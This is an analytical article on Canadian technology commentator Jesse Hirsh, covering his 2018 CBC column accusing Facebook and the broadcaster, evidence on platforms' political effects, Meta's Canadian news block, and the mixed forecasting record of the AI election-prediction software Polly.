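# Jesse Hirsh's commentary on AI and technology in Canadian media

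## Jesse Hirsh's career as a technology commentator

Jesse Hirsh is a Canadian researcher, public speaker and broadcaster who has explained technology to general audiences since the 1990s. Listeners in Toronto knew Hirsh best as the technology columnist on *Metro Morning*, the city's morning radio show on the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), the country's public broadcaster. A writer for the blog Boing Boing (2018) described the job as interpreting the day's technology news for a "nonexpert audience", which also describes most of Hirsh's on-air work since.

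The length of Hirsh's career is harder to establish. The Canadian media podcast Canadaland's *An Issue Worth Torching Your Job Over* (2018) gives the figure of 25 years at the CBC, which would mean a start in about 1993. Hirsh's *Media*, a web page for producers looking for guests, counts more than three decades in broadcasting as of 2026, which is roughly consistent. A speakers' bureau page, NSB's *Jesse Hirsh*, lists only "a decade and a half" of radio and television work, but that line is probably old, since the same page carries a client's review from 2024. The 25 years are best taken as a round number, and they were not spent as a CBC employee. Hirsh was a regular outside contributor, and told *Metro Morning* listeners in November 2018 that the CBC was a corporation "which I do not work for". That status affects what a columnist can say, as discussed below.

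Hirsh also had a weekly television spot about technology on CBC Newsworld, the CBC's cable news channel. The CBC renamed the channel in 2009, so the spot presumably dates from before then. NSB also lists work for several private stations and for TVO, Ontario's public educational broadcaster. Hirsh appears in a documentary about election forecasting that TVO released in 2020.

More recently, Hirsh's appearances have moved towards podcasts. Hirsh explained internet regulation on *The Big Story*, a Canadian news podcast, and its host, Jordan Heath-Rawlings, interviewed Hirsh again in March 2025 for another show, *Elbows Up*. Hirsh also has a regular radio slot as the "techxpert" on MyFM, a group of local stations in Ontario, but does not say when it began.

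*There is only one Jesse Hirsh*, on the podcast directory Radio and Podcast, includes a 2026 episode description about Hirsh's decision to leave the mainstream media for a farm in rural Eastern Ontario. "Leave" slightly overstates the change, since Hirsh has a recurring slot on commercial radio. But the move is relevant to Hirsh's commentary because Hirsh presents the farm as a source of "literal and critical distance" from the places where the technology industry gathers.

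### How a radio technology column works

A technology column is a regular radio slot in which a host questions an outside commentator about technology news. It usually starts from a peg, an event from the past few days that provides a reason to discuss the subject now. The host introduces it and asks roughly what a listener would ask. The columnist explains what happened and why it matters, and often adds an opinion or some advice.

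The slots are short. Joel's *The Artificial Intelligence Takeover And More On CHOM 97.7 FM* describes one on a Montreal commercial station that aired every Monday at 7:10 a.m. and lasted about ten minutes. In ruk.ca's *CBC*, a Prince Edward Island blogger describes cutting a 700-word blog post to 500 words for a three-minute commentary on the local CBC morning show. This took about an hour, mostly spent removing long quotations and side matter. At that pace of about 170 words a minute, ten minutes hold perhaps 1,700 words, and in an interview the host uses some of them.

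*The pros and cons of in-store WiFi* (Misener, 2011) is a typical short column by Dan Misener, another CBC technology columnist. It responded to a prediction by the consulting firm Deloitte that Canadian stores would start offering free wireless internet. Misener opened with the familiar scene of a shopper who is about to buy something but has second thoughts. His practical point was that free WiFi makes it easier to compare prices, but open connections bring security and privacy problems. Listeners could follow the column while making breakfast and act on it the same day.

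The format is much worse at conveying evidence. The audience can't look at a newspaper investigation that a columnist mentions, or stop to ask where a statistic came from. The company under discussion usually has no representative in the studio either. If the columnist gets something wrong about Facebook, only the host can object, and the host usually knows less about Facebook than the columnist does. All of this favours one clear claim, stated with conviction and without qualifications. So a blunt sentence from a radio column may or may not summarize a more careful view, and the recording alone is often not enough to tell.

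The columnist's employer and the number of shows that take the column also matter. Misener was on the CBC's staff and described, in *how does one get a job producing public radio*, combining the column with a producer's job on *Spark*, the CBC's national program about technology and culture. According to *Dan Misener*, a University of Toronto instructor biography, the column airs on 19 local afternoon shows every week.

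The CBC can spread one guest that widely through what it calls syndication. In *Radio GaGa*, the author Rod McQueen recalled promoting a book this way from a Toronto studio "the size of a broom closet," where he taped 11 ten-minute interviews in three hours for stations from Newfoundland to Vancouver Island. A guest who does this needs material that works equally well in Yellowknife and Sudbury, and each host gets ten minutes and no follow-up.

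Hirsh, by contrast, had what the Association for Media Literacy (AML), which promotes teaching about the media, calls a "regular time slot" on *Metro Morning*, a single city's show. A host who speaks regularly to the same columnist learns that columnist's views and can challenge them, and the columnist can return to a subject without explaining it from the beginning. Hirsh was also an outsider, and a public broadcaster invites outside columnists partly for their opinions, which it expects its own reporters to keep to themselves. An outside columnist, however, has no claim to be invited back. In November 2018, Hirsh relied heavily on this freedom to express opinions when a column about Facebook turned into a challenge to the CBC over its own dealings with the company.

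### Algorithmic media and the question of power

Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube are online services that carry and rank what other people publish. Hirsh focuses on the ranking. According to Hirsh's own biography, Hirsh has a master's degree in algorithmic media from Toronto Metropolitan University.

In algorithmic media, software rather than an editor decides what each person sees. A newspaper editor makes one front page for everybody, whereas a platform makes a separate one for each user and updates it throughout the day. Broadly, the software gathers items it could show, such as friends' posts, videos and advertisements, then uses the person's past behaviour to estimate how likely they are to click on, watch or reply to each one. It ranks the items by those estimates and shows the top ones. It then records what the person does next and uses that in the next round of estimates.

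Employees decide what the software should optimize for, such as minutes watched or replies. That decision shapes every front page at once, even though no employee picks the individual items.

In the last step, behaviour feeds back into the ranking. Suppose someone watches two videos about restoring old tractors, mostly out of boredom. The software offers ten more, the person watches four of them, and the record now makes the person look like a tractor enthusiast. That reflects both the person's interests and what the software offered, and nobody can tell from the record how much each contributed.

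Hirsh discussed this loop on the podcast Turtles All the Way, in an episode titled *Jesse Hirsh*. According to the episode's summary, he and the host, Jake, talked about how people's habits, likes and dislikes determine the media they get, and about whether algorithms determine our experience of culture or our experience determines them. The worry was that the loop might create a culture "detached from reality". The episode is undated, but its summary places Hirsh in Toronto, so it probably comes from before his move to the farm. It is a reasonable early statement of his position, though the wording is the podcast's.

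The worry is partly justified. Software optimized for clicks isn't optimized for accuracy, so nothing in the loop corrects it when inaccurate content attracts more clicks. But that doesn't mean this happens often. People click on plenty of true things, and newspaper editors considered sales when choosing stories long before platforms existed. How much the ranking changes a culture depends on how different people's reading and viewing would be without it, which has to be measured and can't be inferred from a description of the loop.

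According to the same summary, the whole conversation is concerned with where power lies and "who or what" is creating the systems people live by. The words "or what" leave open the possibility that nobody is in charge and the loop simply runs, but Hirsh tends to look for somebody who is. On *Metro Morning* in 2018, Hirsh asked to hear from the CBC's senior managers. NSB's description of a talk on farm technology says that robots and automation could help to feed the world, but that this depends on how people use the technology "and more importantly who controls it". Another talk listed there, on computer security, argues against blaming users for breaches when they lack the knowledge to protect themselves, and proposes that professionals design tools together with the people who will use them. Because a speakers' bureau exists to sell talks, these blurbs are weak evidence of how Hirsh argues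 when challenged, but they are decent evidence of the themes Hirsh keeps returning to, particularly as talks with the same titles appear on Hirsh's own site.

Hirsh now puts a manager's version of the question to organizations that use AI, telling them to ask "which decisions do we keep?" and offering their leaders a method for working out, before something goes wrong, who has the authority to decide what, how to oversee the software, and who answers for it. The question in the podcast and the 2018 column was one for the people subject to those decisions: "who has this power over me, and who gave it to them?" A bank that lets software assess loan applications, for example, could keep the decision to refuse a loan by requiring a loan officer to sign every refusal. The applicant might be no better placed to contest a refusal than before, and the bank would have just as much power over the applicant.

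### What survives of the broadcasts

The CBC columns from before November 2018 make up the longest and worst-documented part of Hirsh's career. Hirsh includes none of them in a list of selected appearances, so there is no dated column on AI, automation or surveillance from those years to examine. The remaining evidence is indirect. Hirsh said on air in 2018 that Facebook had complained to the CBC "every time I've appeared on this show to talk about Facebook", so there must have been several earlier columns about the company. *This Magazine*, a Canadian political magazine, published an interview with Hirsh in January 2010 that covered Facebook among other subjects.

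Boing Boing gave a second-hand account of the attitude behind those columns. It called Hirsh a longtime "sharp critic of Facebook" and passed on a remark by Jesse Brown, the host of Canadaland, who placed him in a generation of technologists who had always distrusted Facebook as a walled garden, a closed space that draws people in from the open internet and keeps them there. In their view, the company combined surveillance with the trick that keeps gamblers at slot machines, handing out rewards at unpredictable moments so that people keep checking for the next one. The account is useful for Hirsh's general attitude but can't substitute for the columns, since it describes a whole generation and comes from a sympathetic writer in the middle of a controversy.

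Little of this material remains. The CBC routinely posted its columns online, according to Boing Boing, but online posts stay available only while someone maintains them. Misener reposted the WiFi column on a personal site "for posterity". The text is still there, but the audio link leads to Blip, a video service that closed in 2015.

The Facebook column of November 2018 is the exception, and is now far easier to study than any column the CBC did not object to. It survives because the CBC refused to post it. Other people recorded the segment, transcribed it and put it online, and Canadaland linked to the full audio.

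Hirsh's podcast appearances are better documented than his radio appearances. The Big Story has a transcript of its conversation with him, including time markings and false starts. Global Player's *Canadian cybersecurity and fighting a digital war* lists the *Elbows Up* episode with chapter times. Radio and Podcast streams the 2026 interview from the show *Chatter That Matters*, which runs 55 minutes and leaves much more room for qualifications than a ten-minute column. The *Turtles All the Way* episode has a one-paragraph summary but no transcript.

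Hirsh's list gives little detail about other appearances. It includes an undated conversation about radicalization in rural Canada on *Daybreak South*, a CBC morning show in British Columbia, and the MyFM slot, without dates or topics. The dates Hirsh supplies need checking against the broadcasters' own, because his list dates the Canadaland episode to 2023, while Canadaland's page dates it to November 25, 2018.

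The record therefore includes many long podcast interviews and one famous quarrel, but almost nothing from the weekly column that made Hirsh's name. Readers can use it to check whether Hirsh foresaw a particular development or changed position on it, but only rarely for the years before late 2018.

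## The 2018 CBC column on Facebook

On November 19, 2018, Hirsh went on *Metro Morning* to discuss a *New York Times* investigation, published five days earlier, into how Facebook's executives had handled Russian interference on the platform. The segment opened with audio from one of Facebook's apology advertisements, a nostalgic one about old friends and an uncle who used to play in a band. The host, Matt Galloway, then asked what Facebook had known and when. *Maclean's* later printed the whole conversation under the title *Read the interview about Facebook the CBC refuses to publish*.

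In Hirsh's chronology, Facebook's security researchers noticed attempts early in 2016 to use the site to manipulate the US election, and they told their supervisors and the company's general counsel. They saw more attempts in the fall. In December, by Hirsh's account, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg publicly said that nothing was happening. Alex Stamos, then the chief security officer, realized that the warnings had not reached top executives and bypassed several levels of management to deliver them. The executives "attacked the messenger" and asked who had authorized the inquiry. Facebook admitted what it knew only after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm was found to have obtained data on tens of millions of users.

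Hirsh's outline matches the *Times* investigation, but two of the dates are wrong. In November 2016, days after the election, Zuckerberg called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had influenced the vote. The meeting with Stamos came later. More importantly, the Cambridge Analytica story can't have forced Facebook to disclose that accounts linked to Russia had bought about $100,000 of advertising, because Facebook disclosed this in September 2017 and the story broke in March 2018. Hirsh's main charge is still correct, since executives did know more than they told the public, but he made the company look slower to confess than it was.

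Hirsh also said that Facebook had hired lobbying firms and "conspiracy theory websites" to discredit its opponents. This loosely describes Definers Public Affairs, a consulting firm with Republican ties that urged reporters to look into links between Facebook's critics and the financier George Soros. A website that shared staff with the firm published articles attacking Facebook's rivals.

### Common carrier or publisher

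Hirsh's most ambitious argument was that Facebook faced a "paradox of responsibility". A common carrier, such as a telephone company, carries messages without being responsible for their content. In return, Canada's Telecommunications Act forbids it to control that content without the regulator's approval. A publisher chooses what to print and can be sued for it. According to Hirsh, Facebook wanted the carrier's freedom from responsibility, but the more it policed its platform, the more it looked like a publisher and the harder regulation became to avoid. He argued that it therefore did as little as it could while trying to keep people's trust, and ended up "basically being guilty but not being responsible".

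This is mistaken as a statement of American law. The dilemma did exist in 1995, when a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The US Congress responded the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post and separately protects services that remove material in good faith. Facebook could therefore moderate as heavily as it liked in 2018 without becoming liable as the publisher of users' posts. Canada has no equivalent statute, and a platform that ignores a complaint about a defamatory post runs a greater legal risk there, so the fine line Hirsh described was somewhat more real for Canadian listeners.

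A second problem is that calling Facebook a publisher would not have produced the government oversight Hirsh wanted. Canadian newspapers can be sued for libel, but they don't need licences, as broadcasters do, and no government agency oversees their content.

The argument works better as a description of how the company presented itself. Zuckerberg told Congress in April 2018 that Facebook was a technology company, while its lawyers, in a California case brought by the app developer Six4Three, defended its decisions as a publisher's editorial discretion. The US Supreme Court has since strengthened the publisher argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the majority reasoned that a platform engages in constitutionally protected expression when it selects and ranks other people's posts. American platforms can therefore claim much of an editor's freedom with little of an editor's liability.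 This is close to Hirsh's complaint, though his reasoning for it was wrong.

Plaintiffs have also avoided the carrier-or-publisher question by suing over how a company designs its product. In August 2026, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to a settlement worth up to US$18 billion to end a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media (Karadeglija, 2026, *New child safety measures Meta pledged in U.S. settlement*). It promised safety features, including a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift. A Meta spokesperson said the changes were specific to the United States, so Canadian teenagers won't get them.

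### From elections to the CBC

Galloway asked why any of this should matter to someone who logs on to see baby pictures. Hirsh said Facebook had played an important role in that year's Ontario election and in the US midterms. He also cited a warning the day before from Canada's defence minister that Russia was trying to interfere in the coming federal election. He said that if Canadians went on neglecting Facebook, "authoritarians will rule" and democracy would fail. He didn't say what Facebook's role in Ontario had been, or how anyone could tell it was important.

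Galloway brought up Myanmar, where the army had attacked the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, but he cautioned that "implicated is a strong word". Hirsh went further, calling Facebook "culpable" and the tool that tyrants around the world were using. But a moment later he said it was "not so much that Facebook itself is – is responsible", because its leaders "don't have a clue".

Hirsh was most likely accusing Facebook of negligence, since people can be at fault for failing to look. But this fits badly with the first half of the column, in which the security staff looked, found something and told executives who didn't want to hear it. Whether a company failed to look or kept quiet matters for regulation, because a rule that requires platforms to investigate abuse would help only in the first case. The second would need a rule that requires disclosure, with penalties.

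Then Galloway asked what would happen next. "I don't think that individual Canadians or individual users can do anything," Hirsh replied. He gave no reason, but a likely one is that someone who quits Facebook loses touch with everybody who organizes parties and hockey practices there, while Facebook loses one account out of more than two billion. Many users might be glad to leave together even if none of them wanted to go first. On this reasoning, it makes sense to look for an organization large enough for its departure to be noticed, such as the CBC, in whose studio Hirsh was speaking.

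Hirsh said he was about to do something controversial, then asked why the CBC trusted Facebook and why its programs all told listeners to like them there. Galloway pointed out that other news organizations did the same. "But we're CBC," Hirsh replied. He asked why the CBC would "mandate that CBC personnel promote Facebook" and why it kept up commercial relationships with a company that was "a threat to democracy", when a public broadcaster should be strengthening democracy. He wanted an answer from senior managers. He added that Facebook complained to the CBC every time he discussed the company on the show, and that the CBC had not defended him, "although Metro Morning does". He signed off with "Hopefully I'll come back. But if not, thanks, everybody."

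The last line suggests that Hirsh knew the risk. AML's *The Right Side of History*, which summarizes what he then told Canadaland, reports that Facebook's and the CBC's practices had troubled him for years. He said he wanted to be on the right side of history and could no longer tolerate the duplicity of a broadcaster that claimed to cherish Canadian values while promoting a company that threatened them.

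### The CBC's refusal to post the segment

The CBC did not put the column online and said that it fell short of the broadcaster's journalistic standards. In the part of its statement that Maclean's quotes, the CBC objected to sweeping claims that were "unsubstantiated and in some cases actually untrue". It gave three examples of untrue claims: that the CBC required its programmers to promote Facebook, that Facebook complained every time Hirsh talked about it, and that the CBC did not defend the right to discuss these issues. These examples all concern the CBC's own conduct and do not include the misdated disclosure, which was a checkable error about Facebook.

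Boing Boing called the statement "maddeningly nonspecific" and accused the CBC of smearing Hirsh without citing any error. That criticism can't be true of the statement Maclean's quotes. Perhaps the CBC expanded it, or Boing Boing's writer saw only part. The same article called Hirsh's remarks "100% correct", but he later conceded that Facebook had not complained every time.

That concession narrowly settles one of the three points in the CBC's favour. "Not every time" could still mean several complaints, and the quoted passage contains no denial that Facebook ever complained. How often it complained and what it asked for remain unknown.

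The claim about a mandate is harder to judge. Listeners could hear the invitations to follow programs on Facebook, and Boing Boing attributed them to urging from management, but nobody has produced an order. CBC's *Social media guidance* (2017) covers employees' conduct, such as exemplifying the corporation's values and using good judgment in what they post. It doesn't establish whether a manager told producers to plug Facebook pages on air. Hirsh made the unproven claim inside a question, so listeners could easily miss it on live radio and the CBC could easily deny it later.

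On the third point, the CBC's paraphrase left out Hirsh's exception for *Metro Morning*. The remaining disagreement is about whether management stood behind the show. Managers might have rebuffed Facebook privately without telling an outside columnist, and they did keep letting him talk about the company. But a columnist who heard about complaints and never heard of a defence could reasonably conclude that there wasn't one.

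The CBC had reason to hesitate before posting the recording, because doing so would mean publishing statements it believed were false. But it had already broadcast them, and it could have corrected them in a note beside the audio. Because the segment criticized the CBC, withholding it looked self-interested whether or not the errors were real. An independent review might have helped, but the CBC's ombudsman, who examines complaints about its journalism, appears not to have published a ruling on the column.

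The refusal also gave the column a much larger audience. Canadaland, which often criticizes the CBC, discussed it on November 22 in *The Media's The Problem* (2018). Three days later, Canadaland released a full interview with Hirsh, with links to the recording and the CBC's explanation.

Hirsh's question deserved an answer even if all three statements were false. The CBC did promote itself on Facebook, and it could have made the good argument that a public broadcaster has to reach the public, much of which was on Facebook. But using Facebook also had drawbacks. J-Source's *CBC Ombudsman* describes a case the ombudsman had to deal with, in which a physician answering questions live on Facebook gave wrong information about medically assisted death. The CBC admitted fault but had trouble correcting the error on a platform it didn't control. Hirsh had another drawback in mind, which is that every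 invitation to follow a program on Facebook sends the company more attention and data, with the public broadcaster's implied endorsement.

### Evidence on "a threat to democracy"

Myanmar best supports Hirsh's description. Two months before the column, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council called for Myanmar's top generals, whose campaign had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. The mission described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and judged the company's response slow and ineffective. In early November 2018, Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

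However, the UN investigators said that someone still needed to examine how far Facebook posts had led to violence. Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), which drew partly on leaked company documents. It concluded that Facebook's ranking software had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses. The evidence that the persecutors used Facebook as a tool is very good, but nobody can say precisely how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook.

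The evidence from American elections is quite different. In the fall of 2018, during the midterm campaign that Hirsh mentioned, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users about $100 each to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), they found that this group's views on policy became less polarized than the comparison group's by about 0.16 standard deviations, a small shift relative to the ordinary spread of opinion. The users who deactivated their accounts also knew less about the news.

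Larger experiments followed in 2020, when academics worked with Meta. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a random subset to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, while the comparison group stayed off for only one week. The effects on polarization, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were all close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

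Other teams in the project left people on Facebook and changed what they saw. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and detected no change on any of eight measures of political attitudes. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. Users spent less time on the platform and saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

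These results count against the idea that a few weeks of Facebook's ranking changes how Americans think about politics. They are weaker evidence about Facebook's effect on a whole political system. If the platform changes what candidates say and what newspapers cover, those changes also affect people who have quit Facebook, so comparing them with people who stayed won't reveal the effect. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of misinformation, so the ordinary feed in the experiment probably contained less of it than usual. The researchers also depended on Meta for access to the platform.

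Outsiders still have trouble checking claims about ranking. *Meta's next content grab* (howardalaw, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Brazil's government accused Meta of boosting Flávio Bolsonaro, the right-wing rival of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and suppressing Lula's posts. Zuckerberg denied it. The accusation shows why Hirsh wanted oversight, but it isn't evidence that the manipulation took place.

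Calling Facebook "a threat to democracy" is defensible if it means that Facebook can do serious political damage where institutions are weak and the company isn't paying attention. Hirsh's stronger prediction, that authoritarians would rule if Canadians neglected Facebook, has no comparable support.

### Hirsh's later CBC appearances and Meta's news block

There is no record of a later *Metro Morning* column by Hirsh, but the CBC appears to have interviewed him well after the dispute. His *Daybreak South* interview about rural radicalization is undated, but he lists it between an entry for 2023 and one for 2020. The list otherwise seems to run from newest to oldest, so the interview probably falls between those years. One interview on a regional show in British Columbia is a much smaller role than a regular column in Toronto.

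The CBC meanwhile became warier of platforms and was evidently willing to step back from them on principle. In 2021 it closed the comment sections on its Facebook posts after its editor-in-chief cited the abuse that journalists and the people in their stories received there. Canadaland's *Can Desmond Cole Be Cancelled?* (2021) discussed the decision. In April 2023 the CBC paused its activity on Twitter over a label that described it as government-funded.

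In August 2023, Meta began blocking news in Canada, so the CBC could no longer choose whether to share its news on Facebook. Meta was responding to the Online News Act, which became law that June and requires Meta and Google to compensate publishers for the use of their news. The CBC had suspended its advertising on Facebook and Instagram in July, which ended, at least for a time, one of the commercial relationships that Hirsh had questioned. But in August, five years after Hirsh asked why it was on Facebook, the CBC joined private publishers and broadcasters in asking Canada's Competition Bureau to stop the block.

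The block also offers a rough test of whether a CBC departure would have hurt Facebook. Canadian news organizations all left at once, though unwillingly, and early traffic figures reported by Reuters showed almost no change in how much Canadians used the platform. The outlets, however, lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram within a year, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian university research group, estimated in *Old News, New Reality* (2024). If the whole industry's absence had so little effect on Facebook use, the CBC's alone would have had even less in 2018. Hirsh's case for leaving therefore has to rest on what a public broadcaster should endorse, which is mostly how he argued it.

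The CBC has left one platform but still depends on others. Responding to the ombudsman's annual report for 2024–2025, CBC managers wrote that their journalism was still blocked on Facebook and Instagram and that they had expanded on YouTube and TikTok, where they reach many young people. Hirsh's question applies to those companies too. The CBC could instead try to get people to come to it directly. A reader commenting on Michael Geist's *Bill C-18 and the CBC's Self-Destructive Approach to Government Digital Policy* (2023) observed that "cbc.ca" is quicker to type than "facebook.com", but that only helps with people who have already decided to look for news.

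The block was still in place in early December 2026 but may not last. The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) relays a Politico report that Meta and the federal government had come close to an agreement before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Under the reported deal, Meta would have restored news, pursued commercial deals with publishers and paid for two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective, which distributes Google's money to newsrooms, in exchange for an exemption from the Act. Google got an exemption by agreeing to pay $100 million a year.

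The culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss the talks. Earlier in November, he had conceded that the Online News Act and a companion law on streaming had not worked as quickly as the government had hoped (howardalaw, 2026, *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*). Meta's policy director in Canada, Rachel Curran, said the company hoped to bring news back by the end of the year through a trade agreement. The technology blogger Nick Heer doubted that Meta would accept any arrangement that required it to pay for links, and predicted that the government would heavily modify or rescind the law (Heer, 2026, *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*). In a letter to Miller dated December 2, Unifor's president, Lana Payne, asked the government to reject any deal without fair compensation and said that anything below Google's annual $100 million would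 be a step backwards (Unifor, 2026, *Standing up for the Online News Act*).

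## Election forecasting by AI and pandemic phone tracking

*Margin of Error*, a documentary by Peter Gombos, follows Advanced Symbolics, a small market research company in Ottawa, as it uses software called Polly to forecast the 2019 Canadian federal election from what people post on online platforms. TVO first broadcast the film on October 17, 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election (TVO, 2020). Hirsh lists it among his appearances, but none of its published synopses quotes him. His list includes no episode of *The Agenda*, TVO's flagship current affairs program.

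Advanced Symbolics had been TVO's official pollster for the 2018 Ontario election, according to a 2019 profile in The Walrus, a Canadian magazine.

### How Polly forecasts a vote

A telephone pollster calls numbers at random until about 1,000 people have said how they plan to vote, then gives extra weight to the answers of groups that are underrepresented in the sample. If the sample is random, the margin of error, 19 times out of 20, is at most about 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size, or 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people. Halving that margin requires 4,000 people, which is why pollsters rarely do it.

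The formula assumes that the people who answer resemble the people who don't, which has become harder to believe. The Walrus cites Pew Research Center figures showing that response rates to American telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018.

Polly analyzes public accounts on networks such as Twitter instead of questioning people. An algorithm called conditional independence coupling first picks out the accounts, which together are supposed to form a random and representative sample of the population. Kenton White, the company's chief scientist, said in a talk that he had checked such a sample against census data (*Forecasting Canadian Elections using Twitter* (White, 2016) gives an outline). The software needs at least 10,000 people discussing a topic before it can break the conversation down by age, gender and place.

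Polly then analyzes what the people in the sample write, though descriptions of this step differ. According to a Canadian Press report carried by iNFOnews (2020), it tracks how many people are talking about a party or an issue, rather than the feelings they express. According to The Walrus, the software also infers underlying traits such as ideology from the way people mention candidates.

The company then compares current posts with those from earlier campaigns, when many people in the sample were also posting, to check what followed similar patterns. White's favourite example is the 2016 Brexit referendum. A week before the vote, a far-right extremist murdered Jo Cox, a Labour MP who supported remaining in the European Union, and both sides suspended their campaigns. Online support for Leave appeared to fall. But Polly had recorded three earlier lulls, each followed by a surge the next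 week, and its forecast switched from a narrow Remain victory to Leave. Leave won by four points. The Walrus credits Advanced Symbolics with being nearly alone in predicting the result, though two of the final online polls also had Leave slightly ahead.

Finally, the company converts all this into votes or seats, and Polly's forecasts relied at least partly on polls for this step. Jane Jankovic, TVO's executive producer of documentaries, said in promoting the film that AI "doesn't have to ask you anything", but the forecasting model in White's 2016 talk was based on existing election polls. He planned to discuss ways of moving away from them only if time permitted. Davidson and White (2020), in *Forecasting Seat Counts in the 2019 Canadian Federal Election Using Twitter*, describe a method that combines Twitter data with polls and past results. They trained it on the 2015 election and published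 its predictions before the 2019 vote.

Davidson and White found that Twitter data about local candidates predicted results better than incumbency did. This is useful in a parliamentary system, where national polls don't show who will win each seat. But the 2019 forecast can't show that social media could replace polls, because it used both.

### The company's record

The 2019 forecast was very accurate. The company predicted 155 seats for the Liberals and 118 for the Conservatives, who won 157 and 121.

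Polly's record in the United States is less impressive than the film's publicity suggests. Synopses from the distributor (Sideways Film's *Margin of Error*) and the German broadcaster that showed the film the next year (DW's *Margin of Error*, 2021) wrongly credit Polly with predicting Donald Trump's victory in 2016. The Canadian Press and Fortune's *Who will win today's election?* (2020) repeated the claim. Six days before that election, White publicly forecast that Hillary Clinton would win by 46.6% to 41.2%, according to American University's *Presidential Predictions*. The company's chief executive, Erin Kelly, also told a local paper that the system was predicting a Clinton victory, though a narrower one than most polls indicated (Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa firm’s vote-forecasting system trumps competition*).

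The claim probably grew out of an accurate forecast of the popular vote. On the day before the vote, the company forecast 48.9% for Clinton and 46.2% for Trump, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *Good call*. The final shares were 48.2% and 46.1%. But the company had not modelled the Electoral College, which chooses the president state by state, and Trump won there. Sometime between 2016 and 2020, the forecast came to be described as a correct prediction of the winner.

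Some of the other successes also look weaker. The Walrus counts the 2018 US midterms as a correct call because the company's "best case" for the Democrats was 231 seats in the House of Representatives and they won 235. But that result was above the best case, so it fell outside the forecast. In Ontario that year, the company came within two seats of the Progressive Conservatives' total but wrongly predicted that the Liberals, who kept seven seats, would lose them all.

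For 2020, the company did model the Electoral College. In mid-October it forecast that Joe Biden would beat Trump by 346 votes to 192, and its last forecast widened this to 372 to 166. Biden won by 306 to 232. Timothy Martyn Hill reviewed polls, models and betting odds in Significance and found that the great majority, like Polly, predicted a Biden win and that nearly all overestimated his lead. Polly's last forecast was off by 66 votes, more than some others. The New Statesman (2020) had projected 339 votes for Biden with its own model, an error of 33.

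Some of the mistakes also cancel out in the total. VentureBeat's *How AI predictions fared against pollsters in the 2020 U.S. election* reports that Polly wrongly gave Biden Florida, Texas and Ohio, which together had 85 electoral votes. Since its total for Biden was only 66 too high, Polly must also have given Trump at least 19 votes that went to Biden. It therefore assigned at least 104 of the 538 votes to the wrong candidate.

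Polly predicted that Biden would get 52.6% in Florida, but he got 47.9%. The company attributed the error to treating Hispanic voters as one group instead of sampling Cuban Americans, who lean Republican, separately. After the 2016 election, Kelly had said that Polly had detected gains for Trump among Black and Hispanic voters that the media missed, so the Florida error was in an area the company considered a strength.

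The error certainly did not come from a shortage of data. The national sample had 288,659 people, for which the formula above gives a margin of error of 0.2 points. Even if only one in 15 of them lived in Florida, the margin there would be 0.7 points, but the forecast missed Biden's share by 4.7. A larger sample reduces errors from chance, but it does not correct for who is in it. In 1936, the American magazine *The Literary Digest* collected responses from millions of people, largely from lists of telephone and car owners, and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. George Gallup surveyed about 50,000 people and correctly predicted that Roosevelt would win.

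Darrell Bricker, who runs the polling company Ipsos Public Affairs, had raised this objection to Polly in The Walrus, noting that only about 20% of Canadians tweet. Advanced Symbolics replies that it chooses users who match the demographics of each electoral district. That helps if the 70-year-olds on Twitter vote like other 70-year-olds, but those who like arguing about politics online may well vote differently. What people in the sample write about also depends partly on what the platforms' algorithms have just shown them.

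AI forecasting can still be useful. *AI Versus Voters*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared three AI forecasters in 2020 and found that the Italian firm Expert.ai came closest. It predicted that Biden would win the popular vote by 2.9 points, and he won by 4.5. *AI Versus Voters* also notes that Advanced Symbolics claimed 20 earlier successes, but that count is weak evidence of accuracy without the forecasts themselves, because the company decides what counts as a success.

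### From measuring voters to swaying them

The film's synopses also raise the worry that governments or their opponents could use such data to mislead voters. Kelly hoped instead that politicians who knew what people wanted could lead the way to a "utopian" society. White distinguished his company from Cambridge Analytica by saying it measured opinion and did not try to change it. He said the company removed identifying details, made each person's record look like several others, and added random noise to make it harder to recover anything about an individual.

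Those measures protect the people in the sample, but they don't prevent a campaign from using the results. Without knowing anyone's name, a party can learn that young parents in one region are worried about rent and then advertise to all of them. Whether this is manipulation or ordinary politics depends mostly on whether the ads are true.

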